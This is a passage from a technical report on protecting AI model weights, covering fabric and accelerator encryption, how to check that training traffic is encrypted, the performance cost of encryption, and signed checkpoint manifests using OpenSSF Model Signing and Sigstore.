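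*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that NVIDIA's closed design makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the protection would withstand various attacks.

### The SL5 rule for accelerators

The draft SL5 standard requires encryption on every link between accelerators in a Weight Enclave, including NVLink, UALink and custom designs. It also requires end-to-end encryption past the host (the server's main processor and its software). Thiergart and colleagues want both because each stops a different attacker. Link encryption protects against a tap on the cable, but not against the host, which can normally read an accelerator's memory directly. With end-to-end encryption, the weights are decrypted only inside the accelerator, which keeps them from the host.

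The accelerator must carry out the steps in this order:

1. It receives encrypted weights in a region of memory that the host can reach.
2. It blocks the host's access to that region.
3. It decrypts the weights and uses them.
4. It encrypts anything that has to leave.
5. It restores the host's access.

If the accelerator decrypted first and blocked access 10 milliseconds later, a host with a 64-gigabyte-per-second PCIe connection could copy 640 megabytes of decrypted data. It could do the same for every shard. The host could also copy unencrypted data if the accelerator restored access before it finished encrypting.

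The accelerator must control the block, and the host must not be able to override it even with full administrator rights. The keys have to stay in a part of the accelerator that the host can't reach. This changes the earlier design for encrypted checkpoints, because the key-management service would have to send the key to the accelerator after attestation, instead of to a program on the server.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell's memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. They also say that commercial suppliers don't intend their products to resist physical attacks. Tapping an NVLink cable is a physical attack, so a buyer should ask NVIDIA in writing whether its NVLink encryption is meant to withstand it.

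Even with correct isolation, a compromised host could leak the weights by having the accelerator run a series of approved operations that are each harmless alone. The draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger combined operations that someone has checked. It is still unclear whether either method is practical for training. Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, takes the first approach and removes the main processor from the trusted part of the system.

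### Finding out whether a job's traffic is encrypted

An ordinary packet capture on a training server can miss RDMA traffic, so an engineer who sees only a few TLS connections might conclude that everything is encrypted while RDMA carries terabytes of plaintext through the same port.

The operator first needs to find out which routes the job uses. If the operator sets `NCCL_DEBUG=INFO`, NVIDIA's communication library logs whether each pair of GPUs communicates by NVLink or PCIe, by shared memory, by RDMA or over ordinary sockets. If a job falls back from RDMA to sockets, the encryption policy may no longer cover its traffic.

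For traffic between servers, the operator can copy packets from a switch port or a cable tap and look at the headers:

| What the capture shows | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UDP port 4791 | Unencrypted RoCE |
| IP protocol 50, or UDP port 4500 | IPsec |
| UDP port 1000 | PSP |
| UDP port 4793 | Ultra Ethernet, encrypted only if the first header is a TSS header |
| Ethernet type 88 E5 | MACsec on this cable; a copy from the switch shows what is underneath |

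These are the usual values, and an operator can change some of them. IPsec can also authenticate packets without encrypting them. The more reliable test is to send random bytes from one accelerator to another and search the capture for them, as with storage. The test should use an operation that copies data unchanged, such as a broadcast. In an all-reduce, the accelerators add their values, so the original bytes may not appear on later links even without encryption.

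Operators can use counters to check continuously that traffic is encrypted. With IPsec, `ip -s xfrm state` lists the bytes each security association has handled and shows whether the card is using packet offload. After a 2 TB RDMA transfer, the byte totals should have risen by about 2 TB. If the card's RDMA counter rises but the IPsec totals don't, the weights are travelling in plaintext.

TSS cards must count both incoming and outgoing packets that bypass encryption. These counts are useful because the specification requires cards to carry encrypted and unencrypted jobs at the same time, so turning TSS on doesn't prove that a particular job uses it. The bypass counters cover a whole port, while the counters for encrypted packets cover one domain. An operator should therefore run the test on a port with no other jobs, where the bypass counters shouldn't increase. As a final check, the operator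 can give one endpoint a wrong key, which should stop its traffic.

Capturing NVLink traffic to check whether it is encrypted is impractical. The command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f` reports whether confidential computing is on, but on an H100 server that doesn't mean the links between GPUs are encrypted. The command's output also comes from software that an attacker might control, so a signed attestation report from the GPU is better evidence.

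PCIe is easier to examine because a device's configuration registers show whether an IDE connection is active. Where software does the encryption, the operator can count calls to the cipher, as the Blackwell benchmark did. A probe recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes while the GPU sent 8.25 gibibytes to the processor. A decrypted total far below the amount transferred would mean that some data had traveled unencrypted or by a route the probe didn't cover.

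## What fabric encryption costs and when to accept the cost

Encrypting a fabric adds bytes and a slight delay to every packet. It also requires hardware that can encrypt as fast as the link can transmit, and it takes power, money and staff time. The extra bytes and delay slow most training traffic by a percent or two, but hardware that can't keep up with the link can make a job a fifth slower.

### Added bytes

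The share of bandwidth that encryption takes up depends on the size of the packets:

```
share lost = security bytes / (payload + ordinary overhead + security bytes)
```

MACsec adds 32 bytes to each packet. A typical RoCE packet already has 82 bytes of overhead: 38 for Ethernet, including the gap between frames, 28 for IP and UDP, and 16 for the RDMA header and checksum.

| Payload | Link carrying data, unencrypted | Link carrying data, encrypted | Share lost |
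|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 75.7% | 69.2% | 8.6% |
| 1,024 bytes | 92.6% | 90.0% | 2.8% |
| 4,096 bytes | 98.0% | 97.3% | 0.8% |

Measurements without encryption fit the formula well. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.3 Gb/s with 1,024-byte packets and 97.0 Gb/s with 4,096-byte packets on a 100 Gb/s link at ByteDance. Switching a cluster from 1,024-byte packets to larger ones when turning on encryption can therefore give it more usable bandwidth than it had before.

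Only traffic made up mostly of tiny messages loses close to a tenth. In the ByteDance training workload for recommendation models, messages averaged 20 kilobytes, enough to fill almost five of the larger packets.

### Added latency

A small delay can add up when accelerators combine their results. In a ring all-reduce, N accelerators sum their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. Each accelerator splits its gradients into N pieces and sends one to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 steps, every accelerator holds one finished piece. Another N − 1 steps carry the finished pieces to everyone. No accelerator can pass on a piece before it arrives, so the delays add up:

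```
time = 2(N − 1) × (latency + S / (N × bandwidth))
```

S is the size of the gradients. With 1,024 accelerators, an extra microsecond per step adds 2,046 microseconds, or about 2 milliseconds.

Encryption's added latency matters little for large sums. At 400 Gb/s per accelerator, moving the data for a 1-gigabyte sum takes 40 milliseconds, so encryption adds about 5%. For a 10-megabyte sum, moving the data takes only 0.4 milliseconds. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* measured a latency of 0.74 microseconds for RDMA alone between two servers. At that latency, the extra microsecond per step would double the total time for the smaller sum from about 2 to 4 milliseconds. Communication libraries can avoid most of this added time by summing small messages along a tree, which takes about 20 steps for 1,024 accelerators.

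At 400 Gb/s, MACsec adds more than 100 nanoseconds of delay on every cable. On a route with four cables, that is at least 0.4 microseconds per step, or 0.8 milliseconds for the whole ring. Some of the delay is unavoidable because the receiver can't check a packet's tag until the whole packet arrives, which takes 82 nanoseconds for a 4,096-byte packet at 400 Gb/s.

The delay need not slow the job if the accelerators have other work to do in the meantime. During training they calculate gradients from the last layer to the first, so they can sum one layer's gradients while they calculate the next layer's. If that calculation takes 60 milliseconds, the job runs no slower when the sum takes 42 milliseconds instead of 40. The delay does slow the job during the final sum of each training step, because no gradients remain to calculate. It also slows the job in tensor parallelism, which splits each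 layer across several accelerators, because the next layer needs the summed result before it can start.

### Encryption throughput

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* gives an extreme example of hardware that can't keep up. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Saab connected two servers with 40 Gb/s network cards through a programmable Tofino switch, which encrypted the RDMA packets. The equipment carried 37.2 Gb/s unencrypted but at most 1.9 Gb/s encrypted. At that rate, the 2 TB model would take 2 hours and 20 minutes to transfer.

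The switch has no AES circuits, so the researchers replaced the cipher's arithmetic with table lookups and sent each packet through the switch ten times for every 16-byte block. A 128-byte payload needed 80 passes. With 256-byte payloads, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s.

The protection was also weak. The switch used AES in ECB mode, which encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of weights produce identical ciphertext. It added no authentication tag, so an attacker on the network path could tamper with the packets. Intel is phasing out Tofino. The result is also poor evidence about network cards with dedicated AES circuits.

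Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025), in *RoCE BALBOA*, built such circuits into a network card based on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for each design. The card encrypted RDMA traffic at its full 100 Gb/s. Encryption used 5% of the chip's logic, more than the 3.4% used by the entire RDMA system. The paper gives the added delay as ten clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds, but ten cycles at the stated clock speed of 250 MHz would take 40 nanoseconds.

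They also used ECB mode, so their delay is a minimum. AES-GCM would need more circuits, and waiting for a complete 4,096-byte packet would add 328 nanoseconds at 100 Gb/s. Their comparison with software also understates the processor's speed. Sixteen cores managed only 3.6 gigabytes per second, partly because of how the test started each encryption job, whereas a single core reached 13.9 gigabytes per second in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

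There is less evidence on commercial cards. Heer and colleagues say that the encryption circuits on NVIDIA's BlueField cards can't keep up with the cards' network links. *TurboRetry* (2026) measured about 4 million AES-GCM operations per second when one processor core on a BlueField-3 called the card's accelerator. If each operation covered a 4,096-byte packet, that would be 131 Gb/s, about a third of the card's 400 Gb/s capacity. But this result doesn't set a limit for IPsec offload, because software has to call this accelerator explicitly, while IPsec offload encrypts packets as they pass through the card.

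*Gryphon* (2025) tested encryption in the packet path of a cloud gateway built on similar cards. The delay was usually small, but a few packets took much longer. Such delays matter more in training, where one late packet can hold up an entire ring. Cheng and colleagues put IPsec and TLS below 70% of a link's throughput with 1,400-byte packets, but they were describing mostly software encryption and gave no test set-up. A buyer who wants IPsec for RDMA at 400 Gb/s should ask to run a training job on the cards before ordering thousands of them.

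AWS warns that encryption can slow SageMaker training, especially distributed deep learning. Most of the service's simpler built-in algorithms, such as XGBoost, typically don't slow down. AWS gives no percentages, so cloud customers also have to time a short run with encryption on and off.

### NVLink and confidential computing

The evidence on links between GPUs is much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compared the same server with confidential computing on and off, using up to eight B200 GPUs. The paper comes from Confidential.ai, which is independent of NVIDIA but presumably has an interest in showing that the overhead is low.

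| Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce, four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| All-to-all exchange, four GPUs | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
| Short write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times as long |
| Training step, 41-billion-parameter model, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% longer |
| Training step, same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% longer |
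| Training step, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% longer |

The paper reports a 10% loss for the first two rows, which doesn't match its bandwidth figures. Its headline figure for the training slowdown, 10 to 13%, leaves out the 8-bit result. The paper attributes the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs.

Protection can slow inference much less. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, based on tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an HGX B300 server. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and load, throughput loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, with a median of 3.5%, and only two combinations lost 2% or less. The largest loss came with 1,024-token prompts and 128 simultaneous requests. With 8,192-token prompts, the loss never exceeded 3.6%. According to NVIDIA, the slowdown is greatest when the processor sends the GPU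 many small pieces of work, each with a fixed overhead, or when a workload depends on moving a lot of data from the processor to the GPU.

The Confidential.ai tests gave broadly similar results. A well-tuned mixture-of-experts model lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when it wrote 2,048-token answers. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, and reading takes up a larger share of the time when answers are short. Unmodified software lost 34 to 39% even on a single GPU, where there is no NVLink traffic to encrypt. The cause was a copy from GPU to processor that normally runs in the background but made the GPU wait in confidential mode. An operator who sees a loss of this size should look for updated software before blaming encryption.

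Older figures are a poor guide. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with TEE protection on, and over 41 times as long in the worst case. Each all-reduce was split into many smaller operations that all needed encryption and decryption. Tuning cut the slowdown to about threefold.

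Traffic between servers is still a serious problem for confidential computing. On the tested B200 system, confidential mode blocks direct RDMA between the network card and GPU memory, so data must pass through the CPU. That path carried about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, while a 400 Gb/s card can deliver 50. The TDISP standard should make direct transfers possible again once both the GPU and the network card support it.

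### Power, hardware and operating effort

GPUs in confidential mode drew no more power than usual, and sometimes less. In one test with unmodified software, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but output fell by 39%, so each token took about 29% more energy. With tuned software, the energy per token hardly changed.

Confidential mode also reserves 700 megabytes of memory per GPU and disables the tools engineers use to find slow GPU code. Across the rest of the fabric, every port and card has to support the chosen protocol, which is the main hardware cost. Buying that support with a new cluster is much easier than replacing thousands of parts later.

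Key management can cause outages. If an expired key stops a job that saves checkpoints hourly, the job loses 30 minutes of work on average and perhaps 15 more while it restarts. One such failure a month wastes about 0.1% of the cluster's time, and ten waste 1%. A badly run key system can therefore waste more of the cluster's time than encryption does.

### Weight updates in reinforcement learning

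Encryption may still suit reinforcement learning, even though the training machines repeatedly send out the whole model, because the transfers in published systems are short. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) sends 260 gigabytes after each training step, and its steps average 22.4 minutes. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) updates a model with one trillion parameters, which the training GPUs convert to 8-bit numbers before sending. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) moves a 2.05 TB model, almost exactly the size of the example model, between 32 training servers and 32 inference servers.

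| System | Size of the weights | Minimum network time | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and He | 260 GB | 0.7 s | 15–18 s |
| Licker and colleagues | About 1 TB | About 0.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2.05 TB | About 1.3 s | About 2.7 s |

The last row follows from their formula. Each inference server receives about a quarter of the model, or 512 gigabytes, over links with a combined speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The ideal transfer time is therefore 1.3 seconds, and the real transfer took 2.12 times as long.

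If the example model sends an update every ten minutes, a 2.7-second transfer takes up 0.45% of that time. The extra bytes from encryption would add about 0.02 seconds. Even if encryption halved the network speed, the update would take at most 5.4 seconds, or 0.9% of the interval. Confidential GPUs would be slower but still usable. If the model were split across 16 of them, each GPU's share would be 125 gigabytes, which takes 12.5 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabytes per second, or about 2% of the interval.

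More frequent weight updates leave less room for a slower network. Jiang and colleagues found that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of their time waiting for weights. Halving the network speed could make such a job take up to 27% longer. Running the transfer in the background doesn't always help. In their test with a 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the average wait from 138 to 609 milliseconds because the weights had to pass through the processors' memory.

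Sending less data is a better remedy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) transmits only the weights that changed, which cuts traffic by a factor of up to about 100 without altering the result. If this worked as well for the example model, each update would shrink to about 20 gigabytes. That would leave little reason to send reinforcement-learning updates unencrypted, even in a cluster that doesn't encrypt its other training traffic.

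### Is a locked hall enough?

Many companies rely on physical security instead of fabric encryption, which can be reasonable. If a company owns the cluster, runs only its own jobs and keeps the fabric separate from other networks, an outsider has to get into the building to tap a cable. Someone who gets that far may be able to steal the weights in ways that fabric encryption doesn't stop, such as tampering with a server. The money for encryption might do more good protecting checkpoint storage or administrator accounts.

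This argument assumes that few people enter the hall. Cheng and colleagues point out that AI data centres expose cables and ports during expansion, upgrades and frequent maintenance. A cluster with ten repairs a day gives technicians 3,650 opportunities a year to attach a tap. The visit can be short because a tap may need only one training step to collect most of the model. A passive tap needs no password and leaves no login record, so it can be safer for the thief than attacking a server. Escorts, cameras and alarms that detect drops in optical power reduce this risk, but they have to work on every visit.

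A locked door doesn't stop an attacker who already has network access, such as someone using a stolen switch password from another country. In a shared cluster, other customers' programs run on the same fabric by design, and the operator's staff manage the switches. Isolation then depends on software settings that the customer usually can't inspect.

The case for relying on the hall to protect against ordinary criminals is therefore good when one company controls the building, the switches and every job. It is weak in a shared cluster, or when the attacker is a state that might recruit a technician or break into a switch.

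### A decision for the 2 TB model

Suppose 1,024 accelerators train the model. Each training step takes 10 seconds, including 2 seconds of communication that can't overlap with computation. That communication includes 100 ring all-reduces. Packets carry 4,096 bytes and cross four cables. MACsec adds 0.1 microseconds per cable, and end-to-end encryption in the network cards adds 1 microsecond per ring step. The 1-microsecond figure is an assumption that the operator should replace with a measurement.

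| Option | Extra bytes | Extra latency | Slower encryption | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fabric encryption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MACsec only | 0.015 s | 0.08 s | 0 | 0.1 s (1%) |
| End-to-end at full link speed | 0.015 s | 0.2 s | 0 | 0.22 s (2.2%) |
| End-to-end at half link speed | 0.015 s | 0.2 s | 2 s | 2.2 s (22%) |

If the training run costs $100 million, MACsec costs about $1 million in computing time, fast end-to-end encryption $2.2 million and the slow version $22 million. Encryption pays for itself when:

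```
reduction in the chance of theft × loss from theft > cost of encryption
```

If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, MACsec is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of theft by at least 0.1 percentage points. The threshold is 0.22 points for fast end-to-end encryption and 2.2 points for slow end-to-end encryption. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but the first two thresholds are low enough that either option is easy to justify for a frontier model. Slow end-to-end encryption is much harder to justify, because better cards would remove most of its cost. The calculation leaves out harm to other people, which could be the largest loss if the model has dangerous abilities.

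For a single-owner cluster, MACsec is a sensible default if the switches and cards already support it. If they don't, the company can reasonably rely on the locked hall until it next replaces the hardware, provided it encrypts reinforcement-learning updates and strictly limits who can administer the switches. A company worried about state attackers should use end-to-end encryption, because MACsec leaves the weights readable in every switch.

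A shared cluster should, at minimum, use end-to-end encryption with separate keys for each customer's job. MACsec alone is enough only if the customer trusts the operator's switches and everyone who manages them. If the available cards encrypt at half speed, renting a dedicated cluster is probably cheaper than accepting a 22% slowdown.

A customer who also distrusts the operator's servers has fewer options. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) describes IPsec and PSP as incompatible with confidential computing, and the B200 blocks direct RDMA, which makes large jobs across servers slow. The practical choice today is to stay within one confidential server. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, which is too little for the 2 TB model but enough to run inference on a 1 TB version with 8-bit weights. Training the model needs far more memory, so this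 customer should train on hardware that it controls.

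## Making a signed manifest for a checkpoint

Encryption in transit can't replace a signed manifest, because it doesn't detect changes made in storage before or after the transfer. Sharif, who drafted a proposed internet standard for tracing AI models, notes that TLS doesn't protect a downloaded model after the connection ends. The manifest stays with the files, so any machine can check them later, however they arrived.

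The person who alters a file may work for the company. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. There are also many opportunities to alter a file, because one team usually trains a large model and another deploys it (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

An unsigned list of hashes gives limited protection. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was the right file in the first place. A signature adds evidence of who approved the file.

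### Creating the manifest

1. Freeze the checkpoint. The training job finishes writing every shard for one training step, and the storage system then blocks changes. Otherwise the manifest may mix shards from two different steps.
2. Hash every file that affects how the model runs. This includes the configuration, any code, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model reads.
3. List the paths and hashes in a fixed order, such as alphabetically by path. Two machines that read the folder in different orders will then produce the same list.
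4. Add the model's name, its version, the hash of the parent checkpoint's manifest, and the creation time.
5. Sign the exact bytes of the result.
6. Hash those bytes and store that hash as the anchor, out of the storage administrators' reach.

The training servers should hash the shards from memory while writing them. If another program instead reads the files back from storage an hour later, an attacker with access to storage could alter a shard in the meantime, and the company would then sign the altered version. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. It also describes a second signature at publication as useful.

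The anchor should cover the manifest but not the signature. The company can then replace an old signature with a stronger one without changing the anchor. An anchor also helps if someone steals the signing key, because a forged manifest will have a valid signature but its hash won't match the anchor.

### How long hashing takes

The time depends on how many processor cycles the hash function needs for each byte:

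```
time = size × cycles per byte / (clock speed × cores)
```

eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) gives 2.05 cycles per byte for SHA-256 on a 2023 Intel laptop processor. At an assumed 3 GHz, one core hashes 1.46 gigabytes per second, or a 5-gigabyte shard in 3.4 seconds.

| Cores | 2 TB of weights | 14 TB training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 min | 2 h 39 min |
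| 16 | 85 s | 10 min |
| 64 | 21 s | 2.5 min |

Results for server processors are similar. In *OpenSSL*, a collection of user-submitted benchmarks, 64-core AMD Zen 4 machines averaged 75 to 108 gigabytes per second, enough to hash 2 TB in 19 to 27 seconds. Reading the files over a 400 Gb/s link takes 40 seconds, so storage would be the bottleneck.

Avoiding a second read of the files is therefore important. Kliukovkin (2026) tested this with a 140-gigabyte download in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing it in a second pass added 53%, increasing the total from 37 to 57 minutes. The download ran at about 63 megabytes per second, so one core could easily keep up. At 400 Gb/s, hashing would need about 35 cores. A training cluster can spread the work across its servers. If 500 servers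 each hash their own 28 gigabytes of the full checkpoint, one core on each needs 19 seconds.

Changing the hash function makes less difference. BLAKE3, a newer design, took 16% less time than SHA-256 in eBASH's test. SHA-384 took more than twice as long, but a company that follows the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules needs SHA-384 or SHA-512.

Some researchers want to move hashing to GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model with SHA-256. At eBASH's rate, a single core needs 68 seconds, so several minutes suggests slow storage or slow software. Gan and Ghodsi found that an NVIDIA A100 ran SHA-256 up to 52 times faster than a CPU, but their CPU baseline hashed the model in sequence. A 64-core CPU that hashes 64 shards at once gets a similar speedup.

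The better reason to use a GPU is that the weights don't have to pass through the CPU. This suits reinforcement-learning updates that are never saved as files.

### One hash per file or a Merkle tree

Storing one SHA-256 hash per file takes 400 × 32 bytes, or 12.8 kilobytes, for the example model's 400 shards. File names and formatting bring the manifest to about 50 kilobytes. The drawback, as with a single authentication tag per shard, is that a machine must read the whole shard to check any part of it.

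A Merkle tree lets the machine check a small block on its own. The signer hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For four blocks:

```
left  = H(H(block 1) | H(block 2))
right = H(H(block 3) | H(block 4))
root  = H(left | right)
```

To check block 3, a machine needs the block, the hash of block 4, and `left`. It computes the root from these and compares the result with the signed root. The two extra hashes are the proof for block 3. Doubling the number of blocks adds one hash to the proof.

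If the signer divides the 2 TB model into 1-megabyte blocks, the tree has two million leaves and each proof has 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Storing all the leaf hashes takes 64 megabytes. If one block changes, the signer must recompute only that block's hash and the 21 hashes above it.

The signer should put one prefix before each leaf and a different prefix before each pair of hashes, so that an attacker can't present a pair of hashes as a block of weights. The manifest should also give the block size and total length, because different block sizes produce different roots for the same file.

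| | One hash per file | Merkle tree with 1 MB blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes to store | 12.8 kB | 64 MB, or only the root if proofs come with the blocks |
| Data to read to check 1 MB | 5 GB | 1 MB and a 672-byte proof |
| Work after a 1 MB change | Hash 5 GB again | Hash 1 MB and 21 pairs |
| Software | Any standard hashing tool | Signer and loader must use the same tree design |

One hash per file is enough for servers that load whole shards, and it is much easier to debug than a tree. A tree is worth the effort when jobs often read small parts of a checkpoint. The OpenSSF tools described below offer a middle option, since they can hash sections of a file separately. With 1-gigabyte sections, the example model needs 2,000 hashes, which take up 64 kilobytes.

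### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signed manifests, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in 2025. OMS uses one signature for the whole list of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file is signed separately, someone can combine signed files from different versions and every signature will still be valid.

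The format has three layers. The innermost is an in-toto statement, a general format for signed claims about files. A statement for a model with three files could look like this, with invented hashes cut short:

```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "config.json",       "digest": {"sha256": "4be1..."}},
    {"name": "model.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "a07c..."}},
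    {"name": "tokenizer.json",    "digest": {"sha256": "d93f..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://lab.example/checkpoint/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "model": "chat-large",
    "version": 42,
    "parent": "sha256:71e5...",
    "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The subject lists the files, and the predicate holds further claims about them. This example uses a predicate type the company defined. OMS has its own type, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists support for custom fields as future work. A company that uses the standard tool can instead save the name, version, parent and time in a small file inside the checkpoint, which the tool will hash with the other files. The tool's output may also differ from the example, with a single root hash as the subject and the list of files in the predicate.

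The middle layer is a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement and its signature. The signature covers the following bytes:

```
"DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json " + length + " " + statement
```

The number 28 is the length of the type name that follows it. Including the type stops an attacker from presenting the signed bytes as another kind of document. The loader checks the signature before it interprets the statement, so differences in how programs format JSON don't affect the check.

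The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material needed to check the signature. Depending on the signing method, this is a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with proof that the signature appears in a log. A public key in the bundle is not enough to authenticate the manifest, because an attacker can sign an altered manifest with a new key and include the matching public key. The loader must be configured in advance with the keys or authorities to trust.

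The finished bundle is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights and works with any model format.

### Choosing a signing method

Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module is the simplest method to understand. The key never leaves the device, and the device signs only a short message, so the device's speed hardly matters even for a 14 TB checkpoint. But an attacker who takes over the server connected to the device can use it to sign something else, so the device should require separate approval for each release.

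Certificates from an internal certificate authority suit a company with many signers. The authority can issue a signing certificate to each training job, and loaders need to trust only the authority. These certificates must be separate from those used for mutual TLS, or a monitoring service with a valid TLS certificate might also be able to sign models. The company also needs trusted timestamps, because a loader may have to check a signature years after the certificate expires.

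Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the open-source signing project replaces long-lived keys with identities. The training job proves its identity with a token from a login provider and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign a model. The job then signs the manifest. A public log records the signature and certificate, so anyone can later confirm that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

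| Method | What a thief needs in order to sign | Main burden | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a hardware module | Control of the signing server, and any approvals the device requires | Managing and backing up the device | Final releases |
| Organisation's certificates | A job's signing key, or a way to obtain a certificate | Running an authority and keeping timestamps | Training checkpoints |
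| Sigstore with a public log | An identity token | Watching the log | Openly published models |
| Sigstore with a private log | An identity token from the company's login system | Running the authority and log | Large private laboratories |

Short-lived certificates are reliable only if the software that checks them works correctly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw, involving a weak kind of Ed25519 key, that gave anyone with one stolen identity token permanent signing access. A company that runs its own copy of Sigstore has to install fixes for such flaws itself.

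### Public and private logs

The log doesn't stop a rogue insider from signing a new model in the company's name, but it leaves a record that the company can find. According to Sigstore, the log prevents such releases, but this is true only if someone watches it. If a cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, the training job should add 24 entries a day, and a monitor can raise an alarm at the 25th.

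A public log reveals too much for a private laboratory. Its entries show who signed and when, though they don't contain weights. Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), the documentation for the OMS tool, shows that an automated GitHub job's identity includes the names of the organisation, repository, workflow file and branch. A competitor could see when a training run started, when it paused, and when the release team began to sign. An attacker could find out which employees to target with fake login pages. The company can't delete the entries later because the log is append-only.

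A company can avoid the disclosure by using a private log. The OMS tool accepts a configuration file that points to the company's own certificate service and log. But administrators who control the log could rewrite it, so someone else should hold evidence of what it contained.

The log is a Merkle tree whose leaves are the log entries, so a single 32-byte root covers all of them. Suppose an outside auditor saves the root on Monday. On Friday, the company can produce a short proof that the new tree still contains all of Monday's entries in the same order. If an administrator has removed or changed one, no valid proof exists. The auditor learns almost nothing about the models, because the root doesn't reveal the entries.

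A private log can also serve as the anchor if the storage administrators don't run it. A smaller company can use write-once storage under a separate account, with different administrators. The company only needs to store the model name, the version and a 32-byte hash there for each manifest.

### Who may sign

The training job should sign hourly checkpoints and reinforcement-learning updates automatically, because there are too many for people to review. Its signature means the job wrote these files, not that anyone has judged the model fit for use. Servers that answer users should therefore accept only checkpoints with a separate release signature.

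| Manifest | Signer | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoint | Training job | Automatic |
| Reinforcement-learning update | Training job | Automatic, for approved receivers only |
| Converted copy | Conversion job | Automatic, after a second machine produces the same hashes |
| Release | Release key in a hardware module | Two people |

For a release, each approver should sign the manifest's hash with their own hardware key. The signing service uses the release key only after checking that it has valid approvals of the same hash from two different people. If approvers signed only a version label, such as "version 42", an attacker could change the files between the two approvals.

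The approvers also need to know that the hash belongs to the model the testers examined. CoSAI describes signed claims about a model's properties, such as its test score. The testers can sign a statement containing the manifest's hash and their results, and the approvers can compare the hashes.

This arrangement still depends on the signing service. If an attacker takes it over and the hardware module doesn't check the approvals itself, the attacker can sign manifests without the approvers. A company worried about this can give the loaders both approvers' public keys and require a signature from each. A Sigstore bundle holds only one signature, so the second needs its own file.

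### Post-quantum signatures

In version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool, from October 2025, hardware keys must use the elliptic curves P-256, P-384 or P-521, and the example in the documentation creates a P-256 key. If Valsorda's inference about 256-bit curves is right, an attacker may be able to work out such a key and forge a manifest.

A company can choose P-384 as a stopgap and use another tool to add a second signature over the same manifest with ML-DSA. An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, has signatures of 8 to 50 kilobytes and is slow to sign, but neither drawback matters for a few releases a month. Its security depends only on hash functions, which the manifest needs anyway. Loaders must require the post-quantum signature, because an attacker who can forge the P-384 signature could otherwise omit the second one.

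Existing checkpoints also need new signatures, but the company doesn't have to hash them again. It can compare each old manifest with its anchor and sign the manifest if they match. Without an anchor, the company can't rule out that someone has forged the old manifest, so it has to find another trusted record of the hashes.

### Converted copies

Companies often convert weights to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers before serving a model. This changes every file, so the signature on the original no longer applies. A new signature on the converted files shows who produced them but not that they came from the approved original.

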